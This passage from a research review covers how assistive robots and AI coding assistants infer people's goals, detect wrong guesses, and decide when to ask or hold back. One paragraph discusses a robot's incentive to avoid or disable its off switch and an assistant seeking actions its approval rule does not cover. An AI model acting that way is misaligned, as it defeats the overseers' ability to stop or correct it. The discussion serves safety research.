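Suppose the person gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the assistant falls back on Y if they refuse. Someone who wants A then gets an average of 0.96 of the help they need, so they lose 0.04 plus the time it takes to answer. Someone who wants C has it blocked only 5% of the time. The rule does far less harm than a minimum weight of 0.35, because the person's answer gives the assistant information that their steps did not.

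If the assistant can't ask, the loss from following the rule depends on the alternatives. If it could put the block against a wall and still provide 0.8 of the help, someone who wants A would lose 0.2. If the only alternative is Y, they lose 0.8, the same as with the minimum weight. But unlike a minimum weight, the rule causes no loss when the helpful action is easy to undo.

Requiring greater certainty instead of approval wouldn't work. If the threshold for X were 0.99, the assistant would reach it at the fourth step, whether the person wanted A or C.

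The rule also has to cover outcomes that aren't on the goal list. An assistant that checked only whether an action cut off A or B would allow one that blocked C. The designer could instead require approval for any action that cuts off places the person can reach. A drop in empowerment would then trigger a request for approval instead of being weighed against progress. Someone would still have to decide which losses matter, or the assistant would interrupt people about trivial ones.

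In Carey's analysis of off switches, the person can earn an average of 0.9 points when the designer hard-codes the robot to obey the switch, because they can stop a faulty robot before it does damage. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it does so, and the person again loses on average. An assistant that expects people to refuse good proposals 5% of the time has a similar incentive to look for actions that the approval rule doesn't cover. Carey suggests putting the override in a small, separate module that engineers can verify, but the robot would also need no incentive to disable or avoid it.

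## How could an assistant notice that its confident guess is wrong?

A goal posterior only compares the listed goals with one another, so it can put almost all its probability on a goal that explains the person's behaviour badly. To notice this, the assistant needs a separate test of whether any listed goal predicts what the person does. If none does, the assistant can raise the weight on the empowerment bonus again, even if the posterior strongly favours one goal. Researchers have built tests like this for drones and robot arms, but the studies in this section did not connect them to an empowerment bonus.

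### When a sensible person looks irrational

The noisily rational model has a parameter β for how reliably the person chooses good actions, and designers usually fix it in advance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot estimate β as it watches the person, along with the person's goal if necessary. They call β "model confidence" because a low value may reflect a fault in the robot's model rather than in the person. For example, someone who walks steadily towards a place the robot doesn't know about will look erratic to it.

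The person in the corridor again wants a window seat just short of the study. This time the assistant starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and gives the study and the kitchen even odds. At β = 0, the person steps left, stands still or steps right at random. At β = 3, someone heading for the study steps right with probability 0.95 and stands still with probability 0.05. The person takes two steps right, reaches the window seat and stays there.

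| What the assistant has seen | Probability that β = 0 | Probability of the study | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps right | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Two steps right, one pause | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Two steps right, two pauses | 0.92 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

If β is 0, the person's steps carry no information about their goal. As the assistant assigns more probability to that value, the goal posterior moves back towards even odds and the entropy weight rises again, without any change to the weighting rule. With β fixed at 3, the two steps would have made the assistant more than 99.99% sure that the goal was the study. The pauses would not have changed this, because standing still is equally likely under both listed goals.

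Fisac and colleagues tried the idea on a small drone that had to fly past a walking person. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. One version of the drone estimated β from about ten candidate values. Another kept β at 10, so it always treated its predictions as reliable, and a third kept β at 0.05, so it never did.

When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions flew safely, and estimating β had no downside. In a second test, people walked round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while both of the others came closer to the person. In a third test, people visited two places the drone knew about and then one it didn't. The three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β finished several seconds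 earlier.

These results suggest that a robot can detect a bad prediction quickly enough to act on it. But the drone had an easier job than an assistant, because giving someone more room is a reasonable response wherever they are going. An assistant that loses confidence in its guess still has to do something useful, and the empowerment bonus is an imperfect guide to what would help.

### Pushes that make no sense

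*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people pushing it. The robot might account for people's preferences about the cup's height above the table, but not about its distance from their body. Someone who pushes the arm away may also lower it slightly, and a robot that learns from every push would then infer that they want the cup lower.

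Their robot compares each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the things it knows about:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here, u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect, and k is the number of values needed to describe a push. If only the downward part affects the cup's height, a push of 1 unit down and 0.5 sideways wastes 0.25 units of squared force. A push of 1 down and 3 sideways wastes 9, so its β̂ is 36 times lower and the person probably wasn't trying to change the height.

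Bobu and colleagues first collected single pushes from 12 people. β̂ was significantly higher when the push concerned something the robot knew about. They used this data to have the robot estimate the probability that a push was relevant and scale its learning by that probability. Another 12 people then corrected the robot's arm on four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant concept, its movements stayed closer to what the person wanted than those of a robot that learned from every push. When it had the concept, the two did about equally well.

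Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding how they wanted it done. That makes sense, since a robot can recognise that a push doesn't fit its model without knowing what the person wanted.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give a general rule in a longer version of the research, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot suspects that all its hypotheses are wrong if the most likely β is below a threshold under every one of them. It can then stop and ask, or dismiss the input and carry on with its task. Dismissing the input would be bad in the block example, because the assistant would ignore the person's protests and leave the block on C.

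### Adding "none of these" to the list

At β = 0, a person acts at random whatever their goal. A designer can get much the same effect by adding a "none of these" hypothesis to the goal set and assuming that someone with an unlisted goal might do anything.

In an invented example, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for "none". Under "none", the person is equally likely to step in any of four directions or wait, so each action has a probability of 0.2. The person wants C, which lies in the same direction as A. Each step that way has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. After three steps, the probability of A has risen to 0.98 and that of "none" has fallen to 0.003, so the assistant pushes the block onto C.

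The person now waits. Someone who wanted A or B would wait with probability 0.02, so each wait multiplies the odds of "none" against the listed goals by ten. The last two columns show two ways of turning the result into a mixing weight.

| Waits seen | Probability of "none" | Entropy weight over all three | Weight with "none" counted as full uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
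| 1 | 3% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The plain entropy weight rises and then collapses, because the assistant becomes certain again, this time that it doesn't know the goal. Simply adding "none" to the list and keeping the entropy rule would therefore remove the bonus just as the evidence for needing it became overwhelming. The last column avoids this by multiplying the entropy weight for A and B by the probability that the goal is on the list, then adding the probability of "none".

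With this second weight, the assistant eventually has a reason to undo its mistake. If moving the block would undo all the progress towards A, then before the first wait the move must raise the person's empowerment by more than 7 bits to be justified. This threshold falls to 1.9 bits after two waits and 0.25 bits after three. A single block beside someone on open ground reduces their empowerment by about 0.32 bits, so the assistant would move it after the third wait.

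The assistant does detect its mistake, but only once the block is on C, because until then someone who wants C behaves exactly like someone who wants A. If the assistant can pull the block back, the person has lost only a few steps. Otherwise, detecting the mistake may prevent further damage but can't restore the goal the person has already lost. The assistant would therefore still need a rule about asking before it does anything irreversible.

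### How long does the alarm take?

Lowering the prior on "none" from 0.10 to 0.01 delays the alarm by only about one wait. A long run of misleading evidence delays it more, because each step towards A makes "none" four times less likely relative to A. If the person had taken ten steps before the assistant blocked C, the probability of "none" would take seven waits to pass 50%.

Designers can limit how much old evidence counts. Fisac and colleagues let the drone's belief about β drift slowly back towards even odds, which gives older observations less weight. The shared-autonomy system of Fu and colleagues caps the probability of any goal at 0.95. From 0.95, three steps that each favour B by four to one lower the probability of A to 0.23, however many steps towards A came before. Without the cap, it would take ten steps towards B to cancel ten steps towards A.

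The assistant also has to remember what went wrong. Suppose it moves the block, but C is still several steps away. After two more steps in that direction, the probability of "none" falls from 77% to 18%, and the assistant might push the block back. Fu and colleagues' system keeps a history of the goals it has completed or rejected and gives it to the language model that proposes new ones. A similar record could make the assistant slower to return to A.

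The assistant also needs to replace its list of possible goals, because "none" doesn't give it anything to work towards. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes several recent methods that work without a fixed list. One proposes goals from statistics about subgoals and checks them against the person's actions. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, a conventional assistant had the wrong layout of the scene and never considered the object the person wanted. The paper's own system could detect new targets with its camera during the task. An empowerment bonus would be most useful after the assistant notices that its list is wrong and before it finds a better one.

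### Surprise, stalls and reversals

An assistant can also look for surprising behaviour without modelling an unlisted goal. The surprise of an action is −log2 of the probability that the assistant gave it beforehand. If the assistant is sure that the goal is A, a step towards A has a surprise of 0.32 bits and waiting has a surprise of 5.64 bits.

Surprise measures how badly a goal explains a step, which the posterior does not. A step with probability 0.4 under goal A has a surprise of 1.3 bits, and a step with probability 0.004 has a surprise of 8 bits, even if both change the posterior by the same amount.

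The designer could set the alarm to sound when the average surprise of the last three actions exceeds 3 bits. In the invented example, the average is 2.1 bits after one wait and 3.9 after two, so the alarm sounds at the second wait. Because the test uses only recent actions, the alarm would sound just as quickly after ten steps towards A as after three. But the test has no prior, so it treats a pause in a familiar routine the same as a pause in a task the assistant has never seen.

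Stalls are most informative just after the assistant has helped. If the push cleared the way to A, someone who wanted A should set off at once. The assistant can predict how soon they would arrive and treat a delay as evidence that its guess is wrong. Undoing the assistant's action would be even stronger evidence, but the person in the block example can't do this because the blocks are too heavy for them.

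Reversals are harder to interpret. Someone who turns back from A may have changed their mind and decided on B, as the posterior would suggest, or they may be looking for another route to C. The assistant can tell which by waiting to see whether they carry on to B, but it has to avoid helping with B in the meantime.

To detect inputs that don't match any goal, Fu and colleagues' robot compares the direction of the person's joystick movement with the direction it would move for each candidate goal. If the two differ by more than 90 degrees for every goal, the robot stops assisting and gives the person full control. The language model uses the mismatch when it next proposes goals.

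This test is lenient. A person could steer at 60 degrees to the robot's preferred direction, toward a different goal, without triggering it. That is acceptable here because the robot gets only a tenth of the control when it assists, so the person can always override it. An assistant that moves heavy blocks would need a stricter test.

Twelve people used the system for tabletop tasks such as opening a cabinet, and 11 preferred it to three alternatives, including steering the arm unaided. With it, they succeeded about as often and took about as long as when steering unaided, but spent less time on the joystick. One alternative committed to a single predicted goal and often chose the wrong one, so users had to keep overriding it. The comparison supports the design as a whole, but the study did not test the system without the mismatch check, so the check's contribution is unknown.

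### Which mistakes look like good behaviour?

All three methods depend on the person doing something that the listed goals predict poorly, and sometimes the person never does. In one experiment, Bobu and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide the robot arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their body. The robot's hypotheses didn't include keeping a distance from a person, but they did include avoiding a laptop on the table. From one starting position, the robot correctly gave low confidence to every hypothesis. From another, some people's movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and after one of these movements the robot was highly confident that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

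Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people did not account for the laptop in their movements. So more varied evidence helps, but an assistant in the middle of a task may not get any.

Bobu and colleagues also warn that the problem gets worse as the robot considers more hypotheses, because one of them is more likely to fit by accident. A broader prior is less likely to leave out the true goal, but if the goal is still missing, the robot is less likely to notice.

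Before doing anything with serious consequences, an assistant could look for situations where the person's possible goals call for different actions. Ghose and colleagues point out that most goal inference is passive, deducing intent only after the person has acted. Their cooking robot instead steers towards points where different recipes require different actions. However, their method only distinguishes between listed goals, so it can't choose a test for a goal that nobody has thought of.

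### The inference ceiling

These tests can also miss a mistake when the true goal is on the list. In the stacking game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot expects side blocks whichever shape a person wants, so a side block from someone who wants the wide shape isn't surprising. The robot's β stays high, and "none of these" would be the wrong answer because the wide shape is on the list.

They prove a general version of the limit on what the robot can learn. Suppose an action is one of k equally good actions for the true goal and one of m for the only other goal. For a person who always acts well, the robot's probability for the true goal after seeing that action is:

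b_after = (b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m)

b is the prior probability of the true goal. In the stacking game, k is 1 and m is 2, which gives the ceiling of 2b/(1 + b). If m were 4, the robot could reach 50% from a prior of one fifth instead of one third, because the action would be more distinctive. When k and m are equal and the same actions suit both goals, the robot learns nothing at all.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive a solution in which people signal their goal. The derivation has four stages. The first models a person who acts as if alone, and the second a naive robot that interprets the person's moves on that basis but sometimes makes mistakes when choosing its own. The third models a person who anticipates this robot's response, and the fourth a robot that interprets that person's moves accordingly.

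With a prior of 0.2 on the wide shape and the standard setting for the naive robot's reliability, that robot completes the tall shape 88% of the time after a block is placed on top, but only 66% of the time after one is placed at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape should therefore put their block on top. Only people who want the wide shape have a reason to use the side, so the second robot can treat a side block as a clear signal that the person wants the wide shape.

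One move can be only slightly better than the other. As the naive robot becomes more reliable while the prior stays below one third, the person must become exponentially more precise to exploit the difference. The proof deals with the limit in which the person is perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computed the results without human participants, so the results don't show whether people would pick up such a convention on their own. Their algorithm checks in advance whether every goal has a clear signal that the person can give without losing anything. If it does, the designer could tell people what the signals are.

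A detector might give people another way to signal the assistant to stop. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave some moves out of their analysis, such as placing a block far away from the others, because these are very unlikely under every goal. They add that a robot would typically lose confidence after such a move and choose not to act. A person who knew this could make such a move on purpose.

### False alarms

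The same sensitivity misleads the assistant when people are merely slow or clumsy. In the invented example, if someone who wants A stops for three steps to answer the phone, the probability of "none" also rises to 77%. The three waits are one event, but the assistant counts them separately.

The result also depends heavily on how often the designer thinks people pause. If people who want A or B wait 10% of the time instead of 2%, the correct probability of "none" after three waits is 2.7%, not 77%. An assistant that assumed 2% would withdraw its help and might undo something useful.

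People can also disagree with the designer about how to do a task well. Bobu and colleagues' robot measured closeness to the table over the whole movement, so the best demonstration lowered the cup immediately and kept it low. Most people lowered it gradually because that felt more natural. The robot treated their demonstrations as noisy, even though it had the right concept, and needed several to identify the goal clearly.

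Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't tell whether the list of hypotheses or the model of the person is at fault. This may not matter much for setting the mixing weight, because the posterior is unreliable in both cases. But if the list is wrong, the assistant needs to add goals to it, whereas if the model is wrong, adding goals may only give the assistant more ways to misread the person.

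The actions of someone with a tremor might always look irrational, whatever goal the assistant considers. If the assistant took this as a sign that the person's real goal was missing from those it considered, it would keep its bonus high and never commit to a goal, which would deny help to a person who may need it more than most. The designer could have the assistant compare each person with their own usual behaviour instead of a general standard. But the assistant would have to learn that baseline while it knew the person's goals, or it might learn to treat the signs of a missing goal as normal.

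### Could records of past sessions reveal the problem?

A designer can also look for problems across many sessions, but measuring how much influence people have over what happens can miss them, as the swapped interface described earlier shows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this more generally. They define goal revelation as the amount of information that a sequence of events gives an observer about the person's goal, and show that scrambling which outcome each goal produces leaves this amount unchanged, even if nobody gets what they want any more. So no measure can guarantee that people succeed if it ignores which outcome belongs to which goal.

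Reddy, Levine and Dragan earlier proposed looking for noisier commands, assuming that people act less consistently when an interface feels wrong. Like the rationality test, this method is weak when people stay calm and consistent while getting the wrong result.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring two figures instead. One is the success rate P, the share of sessions in which the person achieved the goal they were pursuing. The other is the chance rate q, the average number of goals that a session satisfies divided by the number of possible goals. Together they give a minimum for goal revelation, called the satisfaction floor:

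P · log2(P/q) + (1 − P) · log2((1 − P)/(1 − q))

For the interface with two goals that works 90% of the time, the formula gives the following values before and after the swap:

| Interface | Success rate P | Chance rate q | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.65 bits |
| Swapped | 0 | 0.45 | 0.86 bits |

The floor is higher after the swap, because failing every time is further from chance than succeeding 90% of the time. A designer who watched only the floor would think the interface had improved. The designer also has to watch the success rate, because a rate below chance is the warning sign. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system on this measure, because rewarding the system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

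Measuring the success rate requires knowing which goal the person had in each session, and the assistant's guess is a poor substitute. When the assistant blocks C, the log might still show a problem, because the person never reaches A. But when the stacking robot builds the tall shape for someone who wanted the wide one, a log based on the robot's guess records a success. The designer would have to ask at least some people afterwards what they had wanted, and their answers could also reveal goals missing from the list.

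## Do language-model assistants use anything like this fallback?

Some language-model assistants behave a little like a hybrid. The closest example is Empower, a training method for coding assistants that Ellis, Myers and colleagues introduced in October 2025 in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. An assistant trained with Empower writes the next piece of code when that code is easy to predict, and otherwise stops and lets the programmer choose. It has no explicit goal posterior or mixing weight.

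### How Empower chooses its training examples

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of several tokens in a row gives the likelihood of the whole continuation. Empower uses this likelihood to decide how much code an assistant should learn to write at once:

1. Take a program that someone has written and cut it at a random point.
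2. Use a language model to compute the likelihood of the program's next token, then of its next two tokens, and so on.
3. Find the longest continuation whose likelihood is still above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation when it sees the code before the cut.

The threshold is 2^−η, where the designer chooses η. In an invented example, a programmer has typed `for i in range(` and the original program continues as follows:

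| Next token | Probability | Likelihood of the continuation so far |
|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| `):` | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| `total` | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| `+=` | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| `price` | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to finish the first line and stop, so the programmer decides what the loop does. Nobody has to rate suggestions, because the original program shows what its author wrote next.

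In the experiments, that author was a language model, Gemma-3-27B-it. Ellis and colleagues used one attempted solution by it for each of 4,138 competitive programming questions, including the incorrect solutions. The model that computed the likelihoods saw only the code, not the question, so its predictions for each line could draw only on the code before it.

The threshold acts as a confidence test only while the designer prepares the training data. Once in use, the assistant relies on what it has learned about where to stop.

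### Why does predictable code carry little empowerment?

Empower builds on effective empowerment, the influence that a person's actions actually have. If X is the next token the person writes and F is the future text, then, given the code so far:

I(X; F) = H(X) − H(X | F) ≤ H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the next token. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a probability of 0.99, H(X) is 0.08 bits, so the person has almost no influence by writing it themselves. If the two are equally likely, H(X) reaches its maximum of 1 bit. An assistant that writes the predictable tokens brings the person sooner to the less predictable ones, where their choice has more influence.

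Turning this limit into a training rule requires rough approximations. The language model has to predict what the person would write, and the rule estimates entropy from only the probability of the token the author chose. If that token had a probability of 0.5 and 100 others shared the rest equally, the estimate would be 1 bit, but the actual entropy would be 4.3 bits.

The derivation also covers only a single token, but the rule multiplies probabilities over many. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the likelihood falls below 0.80 at the 23rd token. The assistant would then learn to stop in the middle of routine code, where the programmer has no decision to make.

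The measure also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters. A token usually stays in the program, so the future text reveals what it was and H(X | F) is zero. Empowerment then equals the token's unpredictability, so an arbitrary variable name can score as highly as the choice of algorithm. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed with the switches and doors that high empowerment doesn't mean people can attain their goals.

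### How close is this to a hybrid?

A continuation's likelihood depends on what the person might be trying to do, even though Empower never lists the possible goals. Suppose the programmer could be writing program A or program B, and each has only one possible next line. If that line is the same in both programs, its likelihood is 1, however uncertain the goal is. If the lines differ, the likelihood of A's line is the probability that the programmer is writing A.

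With a threshold of 0.80, the training rule would therefore favour writing the shared line immediately, but writing A's own line only once A was more than 80% likely. This is similar to a hard switch, except that uncertainty about the goal has no effect when the next step is the same whichever goal is right.

When a hybrid is unsure of the person's goal, it looks for an action that increases the person's options, such as moving a block. An assistant trained with Empower has a more limited fallback, which is to stop writing. Its instructions also include inferring what the person wants to write next, so it does not avoid inference altogether.

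### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested three assistants on 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A larger language model played the programmer. In each round, the assistant suggested some code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to 10 tokens. They had at most 50 rounds per problem.

The baselines included the same assistants without extra training, some with a limit on suggestion length. Other baselines had learned to write a fixed or random number of tokens from the same training programs. The table shows how often the final program passed every test.

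| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The standard errors are about one to two percentage points, so the gain is clear in every pairing except Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer.

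The fixed-length baselines are the most informative because they differ from Empower mainly in where the assistant learns to stop. Empower increased the success rate by an average of 107% across the six pairings, compared with an assistant trained to write 20 tokens at a time. The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average gain of 192% over a baseline of this kind, which the tables do not seem to support. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits that figure.

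A high acceptance rate did not mean the help was good. The Llama programmer accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to 10 tokens, but solved only 15.6% of the problems. With Empower, it accepted 32% and solved 28.2%. Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that gives less credit for a solved problem when the programmer had to read and write more. Empower had the highest score in every pairing.

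The paper does not report how well the programmers did alone, a gap it shares with the Overcooked study. Both programmers were much larger models than their assistants, and neither could change code once it was in the program, so a bad suggestion could do lasting damage. Empower may have scored well partly because it interfered less.

### Results with people

Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One had been trained with Empower, and the other had no extra training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

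| Measure | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Participants therefore seem to have liked an assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions. The paper doesn't report whether they solved the problem more often or faster with that assistant. Participants had already spent up to 25 minutes on the same problem, so they probably had a clearer idea of what they wanted to write than someone starting a new task.

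The study with people also used a much looser threshold than the simulations, 0.06 (η = 4) instead of 0.80 (η = 0.32), because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer that version. With the looser threshold, the assistant in the loop example would also learn to write `total +=`, although `total` had a probability of only 0.30. The success rates in the simulations therefore come from a more cautious assistant than the one people tended to prefer.

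### What if the likely code is not what the person wants?

Suppose a programmer starts writing a function that reads a file. Nine out of ten similar programs load the whole file at once, but this programmer wants to read it line by line because it won't fit in memory. If nothing in the code so far shows this, code that loads the whole file has a likelihood of about 0.9, so an assistant that had learned to stop at 0.80 would suggest it.

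This is the coding version of a confidently wrong posterior. A threshold of 0.95 would prevent the mistake, but it would also withhold the suggestion from the nine programmers who wanted it. The mistake is usually easier to undo than a block on someone's goal, because the programmer can reject or delete the code. It is harder to fix if they have built on the code before they notice.

Ellis and colleagues write on their project page that the baseline often made incorrect assumptions about what the user intended, but they did not count these mistakes for either assistant. In the simulations, an unwanted design would matter only if it affected whether the program passed its tests.

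The closest evidence from people is how much accepted code they deleted. Seventeen of the 18 participants said they had to delete less with Empower. But people also delete code to fix small slips or because they change their minds, and deletions don't capture any unwanted design that someone decided to keep.

Participants may also have deleted fewer characters from Empower's suggestions just because those suggestions were shorter. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of the accepted text from Empower and 16% from the baseline. The study therefore doesn't show that Empower's suggestions were less likely to commit people to the wrong design.

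### Leaving blanks, asking questions and offering options

Several systems from 2026 also change how they help when they are unsure what a person wants, but none of those described here uses an empowerment term. Empowerment has other uses with language models, such as evaluating the AI agent itself (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*).

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, trained coding assistants to leave a blank for an uncertain detail and carry on with the predictable code after it. In 61% of the 3 million code-completion interactions they had examined, users either edited a suggestion after accepting it or rejected it and then wrote something very similar.

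Under their cost model, the assistant should leave a blank when the probability of the likeliest token is below 1 − c/C, where c is the cost of filling a blank and C the cost of correcting a mistake. If these costs are 1 and 4, the assistant should write the token only when its probability is at least 0.75. But if tokens to which the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 are right only half the time, writing one has an average cost of 2, twice that of leaving a blank.

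Zhu and colleagues observe that models often get details wrong "with high certainty". They found that a fixed confidence or entropy threshold produced no net benefit with untrained models. They therefore trained their assistants on records of what users had changed, which can include mistakes the model was confident about. In a test with 1.8 million real interactions, users needed 37% fewer editing actions per completion and spent 31% less time reading and editing. These averages don't show how many confident mistakes the training removed.

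An assistant can also ask the user what they want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that does keep an explicit belief about the user's goal. A language model proposes several possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then estimates how much an answer would improve its help, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify the question.

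In the earlier example with two tools, this rule would make the assistant ask, with an expected loss of 2. If the person could easily swap a wrong tool, so that the loss from a mistake was 2 instead of 10, handing over the likelier tool would have an expected loss of 1.4 and the assistant would not ask.

On simulated household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that kept asking until its entropy was low enough gave answers of similar quality but asked more questions. The users in both tests were simulated.

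REVOIR could still make a confident error, because it predicts the user's answers from its own estimate of their intention. If that estimate puts nearly all the probability on the wrong intention, REVOIR will predict an answer that confirms that intention and assign little value to asking.

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that an assistant unsure of a person's preferences should act if one action is acceptable under every preference the person might have, and ask if each preference can be met but no single action suits them all. In their tests on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, language-model agents sometimes chose correctly between acting and asking but still failed to produce a usable action or question.

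Asking a question also helps little when people don't yet know what they want. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to offer varied options at first, then refine one as the person's preferences become clearer. Their simulated users start with a broad wish, such as a poem about an animal, and discover more specific ones, such as a poem about a cat, when the assistant mentions or demonstrates them. The assistant earns a point for each preference the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long response.

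The trained assistants helped simulated users discover about 10% more of their preferences than the best baselines, and the conversations were about a third shorter. In a study with 75 people, participants were more satisfied and finished writing tasks sooner. The assistants' shift from exploring to refining resembles the handover in a hybrid, but the reward is for discovering preferences rather than keeping options open.

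The simulation assumes that people never abandon a preference once they have discovered it, so it can't show what happens when an early suggestion leads someone in a direction they later regret. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction. Such a person might come to want whatever the assistant suggested first, and their later choices would then seem to confirm that it had understood them.
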